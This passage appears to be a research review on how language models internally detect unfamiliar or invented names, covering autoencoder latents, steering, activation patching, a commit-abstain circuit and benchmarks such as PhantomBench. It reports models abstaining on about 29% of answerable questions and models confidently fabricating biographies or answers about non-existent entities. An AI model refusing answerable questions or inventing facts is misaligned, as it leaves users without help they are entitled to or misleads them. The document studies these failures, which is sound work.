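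They also considered whether the latents simply respond to improbable tokens, since the end of an unfamiliar name is usually hard to predict, whereas "James" is easy to predict after "LeBron". On ordinary web text, the correlation between a latent's activity and the probability of the current token was at most 0.067 in all three models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each of the two latents in Gemma 2 2B is active on roughly one token in 200, and a latent that is active so rarely can hardly correlate strongly with a property that varies over every token. The tokens that activated the unknown-entity latents did tend to be less probable than average. A more direct test would compare known and unknown names whose last tokens are equally probable.

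### Making the model refuse or answer

The autoencoders were trained on the base version of Gemma 2, but the team used their latents to steer the chat version, which has learned to decline some questions. For 100 questions about unknown entities, they added the unknown-entity direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. This raised refusals in Gemma 2 2B to almost 100%. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly. Ten randomly chosen latents served as controls.

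The researchers also altered the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction. For a direction $d$ of length 1, written as a row, this means

$$W^{\text{new}} = W - W d^{\top} d$$

for every weight matrix $W$ that adds to the residual stream. The formula subtracts the part of each row that points along $d$ and leaves the rest alone. Refusals fell sharply. This is better evidence than the steering result that the chat model normally uses the direction, because it takes something away instead of adding a large artificial signal. On the researchers' interpretation, assistant training put to use a distinction that the base model already made.

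Without steering, Gemma 2 2B answered that Leo Barnhorst, a real player unknown to the model, was born in Berlin. At a steering strength of 200 or 300, it answered that it had no access to such information. At 500, it described him as a professional soccer player, although the dataset consists of basketball players. From 800, it changed his name to Barnhart, and at 1,200 its answer began with a fragment of a word. The team's main experiments used strengths of 400 to 550, about twice the length of the residual stream vector, so some of the steered answers may be confused rather than simply cautious.

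Che and Li repeated the steering at strength 400 on 400 questions. Abstentions rose from 33% to 79%, and the effect appeared for all four types of entity. But when they scored the same steered answers with the original method, which searches for stock refusal phrases, the abstention rate was 92%. Presumably some answers contained both a stock phrase and an attempt at an answer, so the original figure of almost 100% is probably somewhat too high.

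#### A newer model, and three that never refuse

Brzezinka obtained an even stronger effect in Gemma-4-12B, using a direction computed from average activations instead of an autoencoder latent. With no steering, the model refused 81% of questions about 42 obscure real athletes. Steering towards the "familiar" side reduced this to zero, and the model fluently invented biographies. Steering the other way raised refusals for 42 famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Random directions of the same size never produced a refusal, and at the higher strengths they turned the text into nonsense. Brzezinka applied the steering at every position, including the answer as the model wrote it, so the experiment shows more clearly what the direction can do than what it does in normal use.

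The largest models he tested from three other families, Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3, never refused in 1,600 answers each, although probes could distinguish real names from invented ones in all three. A familiarity signal is not enough to make a model abstain. Training also has to connect the signal to refusal, and even in Gemma-4-12B that connection is selective. The model refused 52–64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of questions about cities. It seems to have learned to refuse mainly when asked about biographies.

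### Less attention to the name

To study how the latents affect recall, Ferrando and colleagues then used activation patching to find the attention heads that carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, two heads mattered across entity types, head 5 in layer 18 (L18H5) and head 3 in layer 20 (L20H3). These heads promote words like "Westfalen" and "Germany" for the German city of Detmold, and "reggae" and "Jamaican" for the song "Boombastic".

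Both heads attended more to the end of a known name than to the end of an unknown one. Adding the unknown-entity direction lowered this attention even for known entities, and adding the known-entity direction raised it. So the unknown-entity latent may both make a refusal more likely and weaken the recall of facts. If the model answers anyway, it would have less information about the name and rely more on the wording of the question, which would help to explain why a wrong answer is so often the type of answer the question asks for.

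The team checked these changes in attention by comparing each top latent with ten random ones over 100 prompts. The table shows in how many of the ten comparisons the expected change was significantly larger for the top latent.

| Model | Known-entity latent raises attention | Unknown-entity latent lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 10 |

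The weak result in Gemma 2 9B may come from the choice of latent, since the second-ranked unknown-entity latent in that model passed nine of the ten comparisons. Steering also changed refusals less in the two larger models than in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama, the known-entity latent did not reduce refusals. The mechanism may be spread across more latents in larger models, but two larger models from different families are too few to establish a trend.

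The latents also had a small effect on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When the team asked Gemma 2 2B, yes or no, whether it was sure it knew a given entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for entities it did not know. Its direct answers therefore made poor use of whatever information the latents carry. The unknown-entity direction weakened the preference for "yes" on known entities, and the known-entity direction slightly strengthened it on unknown ones.

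### Does the model normally rely on these latents?

Steering at twice the length of the residual stream could work by disturbing the model in a way that no real name does, so Che and Li measured how active the unknown-entity latent normally gets. Across 400 new questions about unknown entities, its value at the name was typically about 5 and never above 32. The published steering pushes it to about 118.

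They then set the latent to chosen values at only the name's last token. At 15.5, close to the top of its normal range, abstentions rose from 37% to 38.5%, which could easily be chance. At 118, abstentions rose to 49%, still far below the 79% that Che and Li got by steering the name and the tokens after it. Much of the published effect therefore seems to come from editing the end of the prompt, where the model is about to begin its answer.

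The attention results may be less vulnerable to this objection. Ferrando and colleagues measured attention at a strength of only 100 in the Gemma models and 20 in Llama. Based on Che and Li's measurements, a strength of 100 would bring the latent in Gemma 2 2B to about 33 on a typical name, barely above its highest natural value. So the unknown-entity latent, at roughly its normal strength, could affect recall but have little effect on refusals, though nobody has tested the two together.

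#### Swapping values between real questions

Che and Li's main test avoids artificial values altogether. They paired a question about a known entity, $c_0$, with a question of the same type about an unknown one, $c_1$. Then they copied the latent's value from the unknown case into the known one and measured how much of the normal difference in abstention came with it:

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[Y(c_0, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)\right]}$$

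$Y$ is 1 if the model abstains and 0 if it answers, and $Z_0$ and $Z_1$ are the latent's values in the known and unknown cases. A result of 1 would mean that the latent's value alone is enough to produce the whole difference.

Across 148 pairs, the model abstained 28 percentage points more often on unknown entities than on known ones. Copying the unknown-entity latent's value from the unknown case into the known one reproduced 12% of this difference, or about three points. Doing the same with the known-entity latent reproduced 5%. Copying from the known case into the unknown one removed 7% of the difference for the unknown-entity latent and 20% for the known-entity latent. With so few pairs, none of these effects is statistically distinguishable from zero.

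A related test used different names for the same thing, such as the video game "Battlefield Play4Free" and its abbreviation "BFP4F". The model's accuracy was about 11 points higher when the question used the common name. Copying the entire activation vector from the end of the common name into the prompt with the rare name recovered almost all of that gain, but copying only the known-entity latent recovered none of it. Whatever helps the model is therefore present at the end of the name, as Ferrando and colleagues assumed, but isn't in their best latent for known entities.

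Familiarity may be spread across many latents. When Che and Li replaced the latent with a direction computed from the average difference between known and unknown entities, the effects were larger but inconsistent. In Gemma 2 2B, copying the "known" value along this direction into unknown cases removed 61% of the difference, while copying the "unknown" value into known cases reproduced only 27%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 7% and 89%. Perhaps Llama has backup mechanisms that keep it abstaining when one signal is removed. In either model, editing one token in one layer could miss most of a computation that spans several tokens or layers.

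These results therefore do not overturn the experiment in which Ferrando and colleagues removed the unknown-entity direction from the whole model. Removing a direction throughout a model can have a large effect even when removing it at one token has little. In a control experiment on a different kind of refusal, Che and Li found that setting a direction to zero at one token lowered refusals by 5 points, while removing it from every layer and position lowered them by 45.

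Known and unknown names activate different latents at the last token, and the vector there may also contain less of the name when the name is rare. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether a model could write out a whole name when given only the vector from its last token. For names that are frequent in training text, a vector from the middle layers was enough. For less common names it wasn't, although the models copied those names reliably when they appeared in the context.

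Galeone and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion about steering. Their layer-22 latent detected invented names well, but amplifying it up to 50 times changed no refusals. Steering with a direction based on the average difference between invented and real cases made refusals rarer. They also built a refusal direction from words that tend to open refusals, such as "cannot". It was almost perpendicular to the directions that detected invented names, with a cosine of 0.12 or less.

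The apparent conflict with the earlier steering results may arise because layer 22 is only four layers from the end of the model. By then the heads that retrieve facts about a name have already acted, and the output may be largely determined. Vicentino's failure to improve refusals in Qwen also shows that a latent can detect unknown entities without being useful for steering. The detection results are thus much better supported than the idea that any latent that detects an unknown name also controls the answer.

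### From unknown names to wrong answers

So far the labels have described entities, but a hallucination is a wrong answer to a particular question. In the last part of their study, Ferrando and colleagues looked for latents that predict wrong answers. They excluded questions the model refused to answer and compared its activations just before correct answers with those just before incorrect ones.

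They used Gemma 2B, an older model with 18 layers, because no autoencoders were available for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They read the activations at a token in the marker that opens the model's turn. This token comes after the whole question, so its activations may summarise the question. They ranked latents by a t-statistic, the difference in average activity before right and wrong answers divided by its standard error. Unlike the separation score, this reflects how strongly a latent is active.

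The best latent predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it was active on passages about undisclosed or undecided things, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation". It seems to represent something like "this is not known", both in news reports and before some of the model's own mistakes. It is a better candidate for a signal of ignorance than the entity latents because the researchers found it by comparing the model's answers. However, they had to leave out basketball players because the model refused almost every question about them. Wrong answers are also presumably more common for obscure entities, so the latent could still partly reflect how famous an entity is.

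Probes do better than a single latent. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained them to flag false entities that a model itself produces while writing a long answer. Simple linear probes had AUROCs above 0.85, and probes that also make small changes to the model had AUROCs above 0.89. But with a false alarm rate of 10% on genuine entities, the detectors caught at most about 70% of the hallucinated ones. The results show that information about such mistakes is available while the model is writing, but not whether it comes from a lack of familiarity with the name.

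### When the question has no answer

A model can also recognise every name in a question and still have no way to answer it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how models decide between answering and abstaining in such cases. They used three sets of real questions:

| Question set | Why some questions have no answer |
|---|---|
| KUQ | Nobody knows, because the question is about an unsolved problem or the future |
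| SQuAD 2.0 | The accompanying passage does not contain the answer |
| MuSiQue | Answering takes several steps, and a document needed for one of them is missing |

They sampled 1,000 questions from each set, half of them answerable, and tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each question, they compared the model's scores for possible first tokens of its reply:

$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} z_t(x)$$

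$z_t(x)$ is the score of token $t$ after question $x$. The set $\mathcal{A}$ contains 17 tokens that usually begin an abstention, such as "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "Unclear", and $\mathcal{C}$ contains all other tokens. The model leans towards answering if $\Delta$ is positive and towards abstaining if it is negative. The sign matched what the model then wrote in 97.6% of cases, so $\Delta$ is a good stand-in for the decision.

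The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81. But 27% of the unanswerable questions still had a positive margin, with rates from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a failure to act on signals that the model has. Their results also show the opposite mistake at a similar rate. On average, the models leaned towards abstaining on about 29% of the questions they could have answered.

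#### Finding the parts that matter

The margin is approximately the sum of direct contributions from every attention head and MLP, plus a small remainder. In one example, Llama 3.2 3B had a margin of +7.94 on a question about whether simple tools and data sharing could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The layer 19 MLP alone contributed +8.27. The dataset counts the question as unanswerable because it is an open research problem, although the model's "yes" seems reasonable.

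Nguyen and colleagues gave each promising head and MLP an adjustable gate, which scales its output between zero and full strength, to find the parts that make a difference. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they continued the training in two ways, with extra pressure either to open every gate or to close every gate. If a part made no difference, its gate opened or closed with the pressure. The researchers called a part "commitment-promoting" if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open.

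These parts make up the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which contained a median of 5.2% of a model's heads and MLPs. The researchers had first narrowed the search to about 80 candidates per model, which limited how large the circuit could be. But when they doubled or quadrupled the number of candidates in three of the models, they found almost the same parts.

They report a consistent order of events. Contributions towards answering build up through the earlier layers, whether or not the model ends up answering. When the model correctly abstains, the margin in favour of answering drops sharply after about 80% of the layers. When it wrongly answers, the margin keeps rising until about 90%, then falls too late and by too little to make the model abstain. In every model, the parts that promote answering outnumber those that promote abstaining up to 60% of the way through the layers.

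#### What the labels mean

The names of the two kinds of part are easy to misread. A gate's behaviour depends on whether the part raises the margin more on answerable or unanswerable questions, not on whether it pushes towards answering or abstaining. In the paper's example, a part adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It counts as abstention-promoting even though it pushes towards answering in both cases. By the same rule, a part that subtracts 0.3 on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones would count as commitment-promoting, even though it does what a useful abstention mechanism should do.

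Surprisingly, when the researchers removed the commitment-promoting parts, 31.7% of decisions flipped from abstaining to answering, and only 3.4% flipped the other way. The models also became much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. This may be because the removed parts included the ones that respond most selectively to unanswerable questions. Removing the abstention-promoting parts had mixed effects, and in four of the ten models it caused more flips towards abstaining than away from it.

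The running total of contributions is therefore stronger evidence for an early push and a late correction than a count of the two kinds of part. But the total includes only what each part adds directly to the scores for the first token. An early layer could encode that a question is unanswerable and pass this information to later layers without changing the margin.

The individual contributions contain more information than their sum. A small classifier trained on them was right about whether to answer in 81% of cases, compared with 69% for the sign of the margin. It also reduced unnecessary abstentions from 32% to 13%. Accuracy improved by about 22 points on KUQ but by only 7 or 8 on the other two sets. Questions about open research problems and future events may be easier to recognise from their wording than questions with a missing passage.

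#### What this adds to entity recognition

None of the three sets isolates unfamiliar names. A question in SQuAD 2.0 may be about a famous election and be unanswerable only because the passage omits the answer. The study also excludes wrong answers to answerable questions, a category that would include most mistakes about obscure real entities. For example, the question of where Leo Barnhorst was born has an answer, so Gemma's reply of "Berlin" falls outside the study. The results cannot show whether an unfamiliar name affects the same attention heads and MLPs as a missing document.

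These findings show that entity recognition cannot fully explain abstention, since models often abstain correctly even when they recognise the names. They also suggest how a model could register an unfamiliar name and answer anyway: the signal at the name may affect the later layers too weakly to outweigh a push towards answering that has already built up. In Claude's default-refusal circuit, by contrast, refusal is on from the start and recognition switches it off. The models may differ, or the two methods may capture different stages of the same process.

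A fairly simple experiment could combine the two lines of work. Researchers could calculate the commit-abstain margin for Che and Li's pairs of known and unknown entities, copy the full activation vector from the end of one name to the other, and see which heads and MLPs change their contributions. If the contributions from the late parts of the circuit changed, that would connect recognition of a real name to the decision to answer.

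## Do models treat obscure real names as they treat invented ones?

Researchers who use invented names usually want to learn how models handle obscure real things, such as a village, drug or minor novelist that hardly appears in the training data. Real examples are hard to use because nobody outside the developer can be sure what a model was trained on. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason for making up cities and drugs instead of using obscure real ones. But an invented name is a good substitute only if models treat it as they treat an obscure real one.

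Two studies from mid-2026 directly compared how models treat obscure real names and invented ones. Brzezinka examined the internals of four Polish models, and *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) counted how often a wider range of models declined to answer.

### Measuring how spread out the activity is

Brzezinka's lists cover athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each has 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names, so he ran 504 prompts through each Bielik model. He took his main measurements at the last token of the prompt, a few tokens after the name. The groups were slightly easier to separate at the name itself, but that is also where an odd string of letters is most likely to disturb the activations.

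Besides probes, he used two measures inspired by an analogy with physics. His idea was that recalling something about a familiar person would excite a few neurons strongly, while making something up would spread the activity over many. He took the activations $a_i$ of the neurons in one layer's MLP and turned them into shares of the total:

$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

He then summarised the shares in two ways:

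$$\text{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2 \qquad\qquad S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) is high when a few neurons dominate, and the entropy $S$ is high when many neurons contribute. In a layer of four equally active neurons, each neuron's share of the activity would be 0.25, the IPR would be 0.25 and $S$ would be 1.39. If one neuron's share were 0.75 and the other three split the rest equally, the IPR would rise to 0.58 and $S$ would fall to 0.84. 1/IPR can be read as the effective number of active neurons, which is 4 in the first case and about 1.7 in the second.

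These dispersion measures need no training, unlike a probe, but they do involve some choices. A few neurons are extremely active whatever the input, so Brzezinka capped the top 1% of values. When he tried three other settings on the smallest model, the best AUROC for famous against invented athletes was 0.89 to 0.91, compared with 0.94 for the setting he used.

He also reported whichever measure and layer separated the groups best, and picking the best of many results raises the AUROC even when the groups don't differ. To measure this effect, he shuffled the labels of the famous and invented athletes 10,000 times and repeated the whole selection each time. The 95th percentile of the shuffled results was between 0.701 and 0.715, depending on the model. A dispersion result therefore has to exceed about 0.7, rather than the usual chance level of 0.5, to mean much.

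### Three comparisons among athletes

The table shows the best dispersion AUROC for each pair of groups. The last two rows show how well the number of tokens in a name separates the same groups.

| | Famous against invented | Famous against obscure | Obscure against invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0.946 | 0.989 | 0.699 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.741 |
| Bielik 7B | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.824 |
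| Bielik 11B | 0.972 | 0.971 | 0.806 |
| Token count, two smaller models | 0.681 | 0.694 | 0.515 |
| Token count, two larger models | 0.612 | 0.518 | 0.638 |

The middle column matters most for working out what a familiarity signal responds to. All the names compared there are real, as in the work of Ferrando and colleagues, so non-existence cannot explain the result. In the two larger models, name length cannot explain it either. Lack of fame and the models' ignorance both remain possible explanations, because the obscure athletes are little known and the models presumably have no facts about them.

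If the activations reflected only that a model had no information about a name, they should look alike for obscure and invented athletes, with an AUROC near 0.5. The AUROC was 0.699 in the smallest model, about what selection alone can produce, but above 0.8 in the two larger models. Probes separated obscure from invented athletes with AUROCs of 0.819 to 0.913, whereas with shuffled labels they reached no more than about 0.74 in 95% of trials. So the activations differ between real lower-league athletes and invented ones, though much less than between either group and Lewandowski.

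The difference could come from spelling, from how plausible the invented names sound in Polish, or from traces of the obscure athletes in the training text. Brzezinka treats the dispersion AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.82 as an upper limit on how much spelling and plausibility help separate famous from invented names. That limit is not strict. In the two smaller models, token count separates famous from invented athletes moderately well but barely separates obscure from invented ones, so the invented names are, at least in length, more like the obscure names than the famous ones.

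Three of the four Bielik models also separated famous names from obscure ones more easily than from invented ones, and in the fourth the two results were practically equal. If familiarity fell steadily from famous to obscure to invented names, famous and invented names should be the easiest pair to separate. Gemma-4-12B, which Brzezinka tested for comparison, showed the same pattern as the three Bielik models, with average dispersion AUROCs over the four domains of 0.95 for famous against obscure and 0.91 for famous against invented. He regards differences below 0.05 in a single model as too small to interpret. Still, these results give no evidence that the models find invented names less familiar than obscure ones.

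### What the models answered

Brzezinka sampled five answers about each of the 126 athletes from each Bielik model, for a total of 2,520. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sorted them into direct assertions, refusals and hedged answers, and found two refusals and one hedge. Both refusals came from the largest model, one about an obscure athlete and the other about an invented athlete. The prompt asked for a single sentence, which may have made refusals less likely.

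The answers did differ in consistency. Brzezinka measured this with semantic entropy. A language model groups the five answers by meaning, and the entropy of the groups is zero if all five agree and rises as they diverge. In the largest Bielik model it averaged 0.26 for famous athletes, 0.97 for invented ones and 1.29 for obscure ones. The other three models also gave their least consistent answers about obscure athletes, although in the smallest the gap was slight (1.49 against 1.42). One possible explanation, which the study did not test, is that an invented name built from common Polish parts tends to produce the same stock biography each time, while a real but rare name produces fragments of several.

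#### A model that does refuse

Gemma-4-12B behaved very differently when given the same questions. It refused all five times when asked about 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the 42 invented ones and 7 of the 42 famous ones. These counts come from a search for typical refusal phrases, so they are not exactly comparable with the Bielik audit, but they show that a model can decline even when asked for one sentence. A smaller Gemma-4 model did not refuse all five times for any athlete.

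The difference between 28 and 24 could easily be chance. In the follow-up study, Brzezinka had Gemma-4-12B give its single most likely answer about the same athletes, and it refused to answer about 34 obscure athletes and 27 invented ones. This is weak confirmation because the names were the same, but in both tests the model was at least as cautious about obscure real athletes as about invented ones.

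Gemma-4-12B answered correctly all five times for only 7 of the famous athletes under strict marking, so some of them were evidently not well known to it. Within the famous group, a dispersion score predicted refusals with an AUROC of 0.955. Among the obscure and invented names, the familiarity score predicted refusals poorly (about 0.6), while probes on later layers predicted them very well (0.96 to 0.98). Familiarity therefore seems to influence whether Gemma-4-12B refuses a supposedly famous name, but something else appears to determine whether it refuses an unfamiliar one.

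#### One direction for both groups

The strongest apparent evidence for a shared mechanism is the steering experiment in Gemma-4-12B. The direction that stopped the model from refusing questions about obscure athletes also stopped it from refusing questions about invented ones, reducing refusals from 64% to zero. But Brzezinka pooled the obscure and invented names to find this direction. The two groups are the same size, so before rescaling it is

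$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{x}_{\text{famous}} - \bar{x}_{\text{obscure}}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{x}_{\text{famous}} - \bar{x}_{\text{invented}}\right)$$

where each $\bar{x}$ is a group's average activation vector. Steering along $d$ moves the model along both differences at once. It could therefore stop both kinds of refusal even if the two differences had nothing to do with each other. A direction made from only the famous and obscure names, then applied to questions about invented ones, would be a much better test.

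Brzezinka found a second direction in a later layer by comparing refused with answered questions. He again pooled the obscure and invented athletes to find it, so it has the same problem. Steering away from refusal along this direction cut refusals from 81% to 40% for obscure athletes and from 64% to 31% for invented ones.

### How far the Polish results reach

The study has one author and only 42 names in each group. He analysed answers and refusals only for athletes, so the results for the other three domains show only that the activations differ. He also assumed that names were obscure based on the kind of person or place, without measuring how often people write or read about them.

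The follow-up did measure popularity, using Wikipedia page views, and the results varied between models. Brzezinka trained probes to separate popular real entities from invented ones, then used them to score the remaining real entities. In Bielik 11B, the score tended to rise with page views (rank correlation 0.57). In Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-14B, the correlation was only 0.09 and 0.11, although similar probes still separated real from invented names with AUROCs of 0.871 and 0.859. By this measure, those two models treat an obscure real name more like a popular one than like an invented one.

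That seems to contradict the first study, where Gemma-4-12B's activations clearly separated famous from obscure names. The results may differ partly because everything in the follow-up has a Polish Wikipedia article, so even its least popular entities may be better known than the first study's lower-league athletes and small villages. Probes trained on popular and invented names may also have learned to detect spelling instead of degrees of familiarity.

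### Sixty thousand things that do not exist

Jung and Gonen used far more names and looked only at what models write. Their benchmark, PhantomBench, contains 62,411 non-existent concepts. Of these, 36,901 are terms from medicine, science and law, and 25,510 are "entities", mainly events such as festivals, elections and accidents.

To make a term, their program first blends parts of existing words. For example, it joins the start of "enteric" to the end of "macromolecule" to make "entermolecule". It then replaces half the words in a real term with real or blended words from elsewhere, so "nuclear chemistry" can become "entermolecule chemistry". To make an entity, the program takes a common pattern of two or three words, such as "Methods in" or "Battle for", and attaches rarer words from the same category, producing names such as "Methods in Intelligent Human" and "Battle for Wagner".

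Jung and Gonen then searched for each result, in four capitalisations, in Dolma, a public collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text. They discarded everything they found and treated the rest as non-existent. This check is stricter than in most studies of invented names, but it can miss real things that appeared after Dolma ends in 2023 or that go by a slightly different name. One of their examples is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug that can cause skin reactions, so a model could sensibly explain the phrase as a skin inflammation caused by the drug, but the benchmark would count that answer as a hallucination.

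#### How often models answer anyway

Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each response abstained, and Jung and Gonen define the hallucination rate as the share of responses that did not. On the full benchmark, the rates for six widely used open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Qwen 2.5 7B had a rate of 9.1%, and Mistral 7B had a rate of 33.9%. The rates depended heavily on what the question asked about the concept.

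The researchers tested another 15 models on parts of the benchmark, and neither size nor specialist training reliably helped. Llama 3 70B answered more often than the 8B version in seven of eight combinations of question type and concept type. A medical version of Gemma hallucinated 47% of the time on invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general version, but a legal version of Mistral hallucinated more than the general version on invented legal terms (90% against 64%).

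The models that declined most often on invented concepts also tended to decline more often on common real ones, so a low hallucination rate does not necessarily mean that a model distinguishes well between real and invented things. Jung and Gonen also checked 64 abstentions by hand and found that 11 contained false information about something related.

### Can an invented concept stand in for a rare one?

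Jung and Gonen also asked eight of the models about real concepts. They called a concept rare if it appeared no more than 15 times in Dolma and common if it appeared at least 500 times. They compared abstention rates across 64 settings, one for each combination of model, question type (of which there were four) and kind of concept (term or entity). The rates for invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with those for rare concepts and at 0.322 with those for common ones.

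Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for:

$$0.755^2 \approx 0.57 \qquad\qquad 0.322^2 \approx 0.10$$

Abstention rates on invented concepts account for about 57% of the variation in abstention rates on rare concepts, but only about 10% of the variation for common concepts.

The researchers also sorted the abstentions by type. A model might express uncertainty, suggest a typo by the user, ask for context, guess a meaning from the parts of the name, or treat the concept as real but say the question did not apply. Most models showed a similar mix for invented and rare concepts. For common concepts, they more often said the question did not apply. Jung and Gonen conclude that invented concepts can serve as a proxy for rare ones.

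#### Averages and repeated models

Each of the 64 points is an average over roughly a thousand concepts, so the correlation doesn't show whether a model handles any particular rare concept like an invented one. It also doesn't measure whether models decline equally often in both cases. If three models declined 90%, 60% and 30% of questions about invented concepts but 60%, 40% and 20% of questions about rare ones, the correlation would be perfect, even though every model declined a third less often when the concept was real.

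The 64 points also come from only eight models, eight from each. If all the points were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation with rare concepts would run from about 0.62 to 0.84. With eight independent points, it would run from about 0.11 to 0.95. The real uncertainty is probably in between.

Models differ greatly in how readily they decline to answer, as Bielik and Gemma-4-12B show. A generally cautious model will decline more questions about both invented and rare concepts, even if it handles the two completely differently.

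The much lower correlation with common concepts supports Jung and Gonen, since general caution should have raised that correlation too. But models often abstained on common concepts because the question did not apply. They presumably also abstained less often on these concepts, which leaves less variation to correlate. To separate these effects, one could subtract each model's average abstention rate and check whether the types of question that make it decline on invented concepts also make it decline on rare ones.

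#### What the concepts leave out

PhantomBench is also a poor guide to names of people. One of its sources was PopQA, a set of questions about things of varying popularity, but Jung and Gonen removed the people from it for privacy. Their other sources cover events and specialist terms. Most of the experiments on what happens inside a model concern people, such as Michael Batkin and the Polish athletes. A model can be much more likely to refuse questions about people than about other things, as Gemma-4-12B was.

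The invented entities also tend to be vaguer than real ones. Two people rated a sample of concepts for specificity on a five-point scale, and invented entities averaged 2.64, compared with 3.62 for rare real entities. The researchers found no significant difference for terms. The sample included only 12 rare real entities, but names like "Methods in Intelligent Human" make the difference plausible. A model might respond to such a name by requesting more context because the phrase is unclear, whether or not it can distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

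#### Right answers about rare things

An answer about a rare concept may be correct, unlike an answer about an invented one. Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions about each. Its error rate is 60% on invented concepts but could be anywhere from zero to 60% on rare ones. Jung and Gonen compared only abstention, so their correlation concerns the models' willingness to answer, not their error rates.

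Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models an open question about each of 4,685 people, tools and other entities, and told them to reply "unknown" if they did not recognise the name. A model counted as recognising an entity only if it gave a true and specific fact that could not be guessed from the question. Invented people, used as a control, had an average recognition rate of at most 2%.

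Models did hardly better on some groups of real people. They averaged 3% on medallists from two national-level olympiads, so almost no model produced anything true about them.

 

Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad averaged 12%, and people credited on the report on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 averaged 10%. Some models therefore have some information about some of the people in a group of obscure real people, a mixture that invented names cannot reproduce. Brzezinka's follow-up shows how the proportions change with popularity. Bielik 11B's answers were correct 6% of the time for the least-viewed tenth of real entities and 68% of the time for the most-viewed tenth.

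PhantomBench is thus a reasonable guide to how readily a model will talk about something unfamiliar. Estimating how often the model will be wrong about obscure real things still requires asking it about such things and checking its answers against known facts.

### Same behaviour, same mechanism?

A model might decline questions about obscure and invented names because neither kind of name activates its recognition signal. Or it might decline for two different reasons, odd spelling in one case and missing facts in the other. It is hard to tell which from refusal rates alone, since the Bielik models almost never refused even though their activations distinguished the famous athletes from the others.

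Research on other kinds of refusal also suggests caution. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) compares abstention over ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and safety, and finds that their internal directions are only partly shared. It also describes work by Joad and colleagues, who found that different categories of refusal have distinct directions, but that steering along any of them produces a similar balance between wanted and unwanted refusals. They attribute this to a core of latents shared by all the categories, combined with others specific to each. Obscure and invented names could likewise produce separate signals that feed into a common route to refusal.

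Che and Li distinguish four claims about an internal feature: that it tracks a concept, that changing it controls a behaviour, that its normal values are sufficient to produce the behaviour, and that the model actually uses it. For obscure and invented names, the evidence so far concerns tracking and, through the pooled directions, control. Researchers could test the other two claims with Che and Li's swapping method, by copying activations from an obscure name, and separately from an invented one, into a question about a famous name and comparing how much each raises refusals. If the mechanism is shared, the two increases should be similar, and swapping activations between obscure and invented names should change little. The method has given clear positive results for a set of features that a small model uses to make verbs agree with singular and plural subjects.

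Models probably treat some obscure real names as they treat invented ones, because a real name that never appeared in the training text differs from an invented one only in its spelling. It is harder to predict how a model will treat names that appeared a few times. On the default-refusal account of Lindsey and colleagues, a model that recognises such a name may switch off its refusal without having the facts to answer, so it should refuse less often than for an invented name. Gemma-4-12B did not refuse less often for Brzezinka's obscure athletes, but it may not have recognised them. Testing the prediction would require names that are known to appear in a model's training text, but only rarely.

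## How much of the difference is due to word frequency and spelling?

A researcher looking for names that a model has rarely seen can measure frequency in at least four ways. Part frequency is how often the words or tokens in a name appear anywhere in the training text. String frequency is how often the exact name appears. Entity frequency is how many documents are about the person or thing, whatever name is used. Fact frequency is how often the text links the entity to the answer to a particular question.

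These four usually go together, because a famous name appears in many documents, which repeat many of the same facts. But there are exceptions. For *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) compiled a list of 100 non-existent things that includes "U-Bahn Dresden". Both parts of that name are common, but Dresden has no underground railway. The table compares this example with three real ones, using rough guesses rather than counts.

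| Question | Parts of the name | Whole string | Documents about the entity | Statements of the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many lines does U-Bahn Dresden have? | common | rare | none | none |
| Which sport does Giannis Antetokounmpo play? | unusual | common | many | many |
| Who was Michael Jordan's first teacher? | common | common | many | few or none |
| How many people live in Buffalo, the small town in Wyoming? | common | common | few | few |

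If a familiarity signal responds to rare strings, it should follow the first two columns, and if it responds to lack of fame, it should follow the third. If it responds to ignorance, it should mostly follow the fourth, since a model is unlikely to know an answer that rarely appears in its training text.

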